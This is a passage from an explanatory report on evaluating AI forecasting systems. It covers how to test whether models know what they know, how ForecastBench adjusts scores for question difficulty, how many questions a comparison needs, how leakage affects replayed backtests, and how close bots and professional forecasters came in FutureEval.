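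Two other studies support the same conclusion. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict each other's right answers about as well as their own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour. A model's behaviour correlated more strongly with the average of other models' predictions about themselves (0.35) than with its own prediction (0.24). Averaging removes some of the noise, so this comparison favours the other models.

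None of this proves that models lack self-knowledge, because they also know mostly the same things. Even with perfect self-knowledge, two models that know the same facts would have low confidence on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either the model's own internal activity or another model's. Over all the questions, classifiers that used the model's own activity did little or no better than those that used another model's.

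They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success about 5% better. On mathematics, it still gave no advantage. Past prices are facts that a model either remembers or doesn't, so they should suit this method. But the classifiers read a model's internal activity directly, and the model may not use the same information when it states its confidence.

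A tester can apply the idea to claims of knowledge. Suppose models A and B answer 400 questions about past prices. The table shows how often A claims to know the answer.

| | Questions | A claims to know |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 190 | 170 |
| Only A right | 40 | 22 |
| Only B right | 40 | 22 |
| Both wrong | 130 | 20 |

Model A's claims to know a price follow a sense of difficulty that fits both models equally well, though they look like excellent self-knowledge when A is considered alone. A claims to know 83% of the prices it gets right and 25% of those it gets wrong. Where the models disagree, however, it claims to know 55% of the prices that only A gets right and 55% of those that only B gets right.

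If A claimed to know more of the prices that only A knew, the tester should check whether B also claimed to know more of them. If B did, something in the questions probably made them look easy. The two models should also be about equally capable, because when only the weaker one is right, it may have guessed.

This control needs a lot of questions. With 40 in each group, a difference of 20 points could still be luck. To detect a real difference of 10 points, the tester would need about 200 in each group, or 2,000 questions in all if the models agree on 80% of them. There are enough past prices to write that many questions, and the tester doesn't have to wait for the answers.

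## Comparing models tested on different days

A tester can ask any model about past prices at any time, but a live question works only once. If one model answers questions about share prices in March and another answers the same kind of questions in September, the second may face a harder test just because prices moved more.

The table shows how much this could matter for forecasts three trading days ahead, again assuming daily moves are independent and follow a bell curve.

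| | Calm week | Turbulent week |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of daily moves | 1% | 2.5% |
| Expected error of repeating the last price | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Coverage of 90% ranges that assume daily moves of 1.5% | 99% | 68% |

A model with an average error of 1.6% in the calm week did worse than the persistence baseline, while one with an error of 3.3% in the turbulent week did slightly better. The last row matters more for a test of self-knowledge. A model that assumes daily moves of 1.5% in both weeks looks too cautious in the calm week and badly overconfident in the turbulent one.

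Newer models also have more recent background knowledge. This is an advantage to someone choosing a model, but it doesn't mean the newer model is better at judging what it knows. Giving every model the same recent readings reduces the difference. The tester could instead test each model the same number of months after its training ended, but the models would then get different questions.

A developer may change a model between rounds without changing its name. To detect this, the tester can ask the model the same 200 settled questions in every round, with search off. If two runs normally agree on 95% of the answers but agreement drops to 80% in one round, the model or its settings have probably changed.

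### Same questions, same moment

The safest way to compare models is to ask them all the same questions at the same time. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 2026 football World Cup. Seven models forecast each of the 104 matches three times, first when that stage of the tournament opened, then 24 hours and two hours before kickoff. For each forecast, a program saved the prompt, the model version, the raw reply, any use of tools, and the planned and actual times of the request.

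The actual time of each query matters because a model asked later may have newer information. The other records let outsiders check that the models worked under the same conditions, which they often can't do with published tests. Xu and colleagues decided not to rank systems across papers, partly because an audit of 12 benchmark papers had found large gaps in what those papers disclosed.

Even on a shared test, a ranking can mislead if some forecasters skip most of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that came 23rd in a field of 539 people in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, which put it in the top 5%. Only 42 of those people had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 23rd among them, near the middle.

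Running every model in every round is expensive, and models released later would still be missing from earlier rounds. It is cheaper to run one reference model in every round and compare the others with it. Suppose model A has a Brier score of 0.20 in March, when the reference scores 0.22, and model B scores 0.17 in September, when the reference scores 0.18. B has the better score, but A beat the reference by 0.02 and B beat it by only 0.01.

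This only works if the reference stays equally good. A language model's knowledge goes out of date, so one used as the reference may do worse by September and make B look better than it is. The seasonal average and the volatility method don't have this problem, and they need almost no computing power. If the tester also wants a language model as a reference, one with downloadable weights is safer, because its developer can't change or withdraw the tester's copy.

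### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench estimates how hard each question was, so that it can compare forecasters who answered different ones. For its dataset questions, Bastani and colleagues explain, it uses a two-way fixed effects model. This statistical method treats each score as the sum of two numbers, one for the forecaster and one for the question. A small example shows how it works:

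| Brier score | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.30 | – | 0.20 |
| Model B | – | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Model A has the better average, but B did better by 0.05 on the only question they both answered. The method therefore estimates that B is better by 0.05 and that question 3 was much harder than question 1. With thousands of scores, it finds the estimates of model skill and question difficulty that best fit all of them.

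For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is simply the market's own Brier score. Dominus traced the calculation through ForecastBench's code. For the superforecasters, a group of people with outstanding forecasting records, it went like this in August 2026:

1. Their Brier score on the 57 market questions that had resolved was 0.0830.
2. The market's odds on the day the forecasts were due scored 0.1003 on the same questions. Subtracting this gives an adjusted score of −0.0173, and a negative number means they beat the market.
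3. Adding the average difficulty of all the market questions, 0.0769, gives 0.0596.
4. The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6.

ForecastBench then averages this with the index for dataset questions to get the overall score.

The third step can change a forecaster's index long after the forecasts were made. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made their forecasts in July 2024. The pool of questions had become harder on average. Indexes from different days are therefore not comparable, but the adjusted scores from the second step are.

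The adjustment also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rises by 0.03, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.02. Since the adjustment subtracts the full 0.03, the average forecaster's adjusted score improves by about 0.01 when the questions are harder. Dominus estimates the effect is less than 0.001 for the superforecasters' own mix of questions.

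AI systems caught up with the superforecasters sooner than the benchmark's makers expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* projected parity for May 2027 by extending a straight-line trend. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them. A system from Cassi AI, which searches for news and combines several models, ranked first. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a lead at least as large would occur by chance 41% of the time. On 10 August, Cassi's index on market questions was 76.6, one point above the superforecasters'.

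The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters haven't answered any questions since 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute says its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a new round would solve the problem only temporarily. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, because the humans' forecasts will start to age again as soon as the round ends.

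Beating the market is harder than matching the superforecasters. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 entries with enough resolved market questions did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because even if all 527 were only as good as the market, a few would look better by luck.

### How many questions a comparison needs

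The number of questions needed to tell two models apart depends on how much the difference between their scores varies from question to question. Suppose both models answer the same questions, the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, and one model is truly better by 0.02 on average. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the tester needs

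$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\times\left(\frac{0.15}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 440$$

independent questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference to 0.01 quadruples the number to almost 1,800.

Comparing two models takes far fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Murphy found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in scores, and this variance cancels out when the questions are the same. If that figure applied here, two models tested on different questions would need nearly 1,200 questions each. Comparing them through a reference model would take about 880 questions in each round, because the result combines two uncertain differences.

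Differences in calibration can take even more questions to detect. If the difference between two models' overconfidence has a standard deviation of 0.5 per question, detecting an average difference of 5 percentage points takes about 785 questions. A standard deviation of that size is plausible if exactly one model is right on a quarter of the questions.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent. By the formula applied earlier to 110 shares, 50 shares with a pairwise correlation of 0.3 give only as much information as about 3.2 independent questions, and even a thousand would give only as much as about 3.3. At 50 shares a week, it would take more than two and a half years to collect the equivalent of 440 independent questions.

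The relevant correlation is between the differences in the two models' scores on each share, and it may be higher or lower than the correlation between the prices. If one model gives every share a 60% chance of rising and the other gives every share 40%, the first will score better on almost every share on a day when nearly all of them rise, and worse when nearly all fall. If the models differ only in which shares they favour, a general rise in the market affects both scores about equally and mostly cancels out of the difference.

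The tester can average the differences within each round and treat each average as one observation. Thirty weekly rounds then give 30 observations, however many shares each round contains. The rounds should also be far enough apart to limit overlap between forecast periods, since ten-day forecasts made on Monday and Tuesday share nine days of price moves.

In Murphy's comparison of AI forecasters, 200 dataset questions produced 591 outcomes because most resolved on several dates. The tests against rival systems count each outcome separately, so the significant results on dataset questions are probably less certain than they look. On the 200 market questions, which each resolved once, a lead of 1.7 index points over Cassi was not significant.

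### When a live round expires

Once the outcomes of a live round are public, developers can train on it as they can on any fixed test. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used ForecastBench questions released between March 2025 and February 2026 to train a model to correct another system's forecasts. The model used that system's reasoning and its forecasts on related questions. On questions released from May to July 2026, the corrections improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138.

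This improvement can't come from remembered outcomes, because the test questions appeared after the model's release. But the earlier rounds were no longer a fair test of the trained model. More generally, new questions can test both old and new models if someone keeps the old ones running, but a new model may remember the outcomes of old questions. An old model's stored replies are still valid evidence of how it did at the time.

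Live questions are also slow to produce results. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, points out that a developer who changes a bot's instructions may wait months to learn whether the change helped. By then the news, the questions and the rival bots have all changed, and nobody can rerun the last quarter with the old instructions.

A replayed test gets around this. It is a backtest that shows the model only information from before the outcome. Chai and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

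| Test | What the model can see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future | A fixed collection of evidence gathered for each question | The model can't look beyond the collection |
| FutureSim | Past events, released in the order they happened | The model acts in a simulated world |
| Agentic Time Machine | Today's web, with later information filtered out | The filter makes mistakes, and the web keeps changing |

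A fixed collection is the easiest to repeat exactly. A tester could give a model the same saved weather reports under ten different prompts and see how each prompt affects its confidence. The model's training must still have ended before the events, so the collection can't be used to test newer models trained on data from after them.

The Time Machine's filter can also remove genuine predictions made before the event if they strongly imply the true answer. Removing these while keeping predictions that turned out wrong biases the remaining evidence against the true answer, so a model that trusts that evidence could look overconfident.

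Some leaks also get through any filter. A check of Murphy's replay flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results that the filter had kept. At that rate, a model that reads 20 results for a question would have about a 26% chance of seeing at least one leak, if leaks are spread evenly.

The best evidence that replays agree with live tests comes from Chai and colleagues, who report a strong correlation between scores in the Time Machine and live scores on FutureX. Their own system scored highest in the replay and ranked first on FutureX's eight-week leaderboard in June 2026. This suggests that replays are useful for choosing between systems. But two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even if one is always ten points lower, and FutureX scores don't measure calibration. A tester could use a replay to develop a test of self-knowledge, but would need live questions to find out how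 overconfident a model is.

### What a tie between experts and bots means

Two forecasters can tie because the outcomes are so random that neither has much room to do better. When events have a 50% chance of happening, the best expected Brier score is 0.25, and a forecaster who is always off by five percentage points has an expected score of 0.2525. A tester would need about 3,140 independent questions to reliably tell this forecaster from a perfect one. With 100 questions, the tester could reliably detect only a forecaster who was off by at least 28 points.

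This makes it hard to interpret the close results in FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which Metaculus compares professional forecasters with AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant.

*FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) explains the scoring. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

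$$100\times\ln\left(\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to the outcome}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to it}}\right).$$

A score of −0.26 means that when the professionals gave the true outcome a 70% probability, the bots typically gave it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03, which corresponds to giving that outcome about 57%.

The bots have clearly closed much of the gap with the professionals. The 95% confidence interval for their score was −28.6 to −11.4 in that quarter and −4.9 to 2.4 in spring 2026, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole change. To make the spring comparison fair, Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on questions the professionals didn't answer, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The bots still had a small timing advantage, because they answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days that the professionals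 had.

The summer result does not show that the two teams are equally skilled. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a professional lead of about 6.5 points to a bot lead of about 6. In the earlier example, where the professionals gave 70%, the bots' typical forecast could be anywhere from 66% to 74%. Estimating the lead to within two points either way would take about ten times as many questions.

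The tie is also between teams. Professionals still led the summer's individual ranking, taking the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Averaging forecasts helps only if the forecasters are good enough. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

The gap is therefore probably small both because the bots improved and because there were too few questions to measure the remaining difference. Comparing the individual forecasts would help separate these explanations. If the teams gave nearly the same probabilities throughout, they judged the evidence similarly. If they often disagreed strongly and still tied, they may have different strengths that happened to balance out on these questions.

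Other kinds of question might also reveal differences between models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that their skill may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions.

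A tie in accuracy doesn't show that bots and professionals are equally well calibrated either. Both teams answered the same 63 yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament. Sorting each team's forecasts into ten confidence groups would leave about six in each group, too few to tell whether events given a 70% chance happened 70% of the time.
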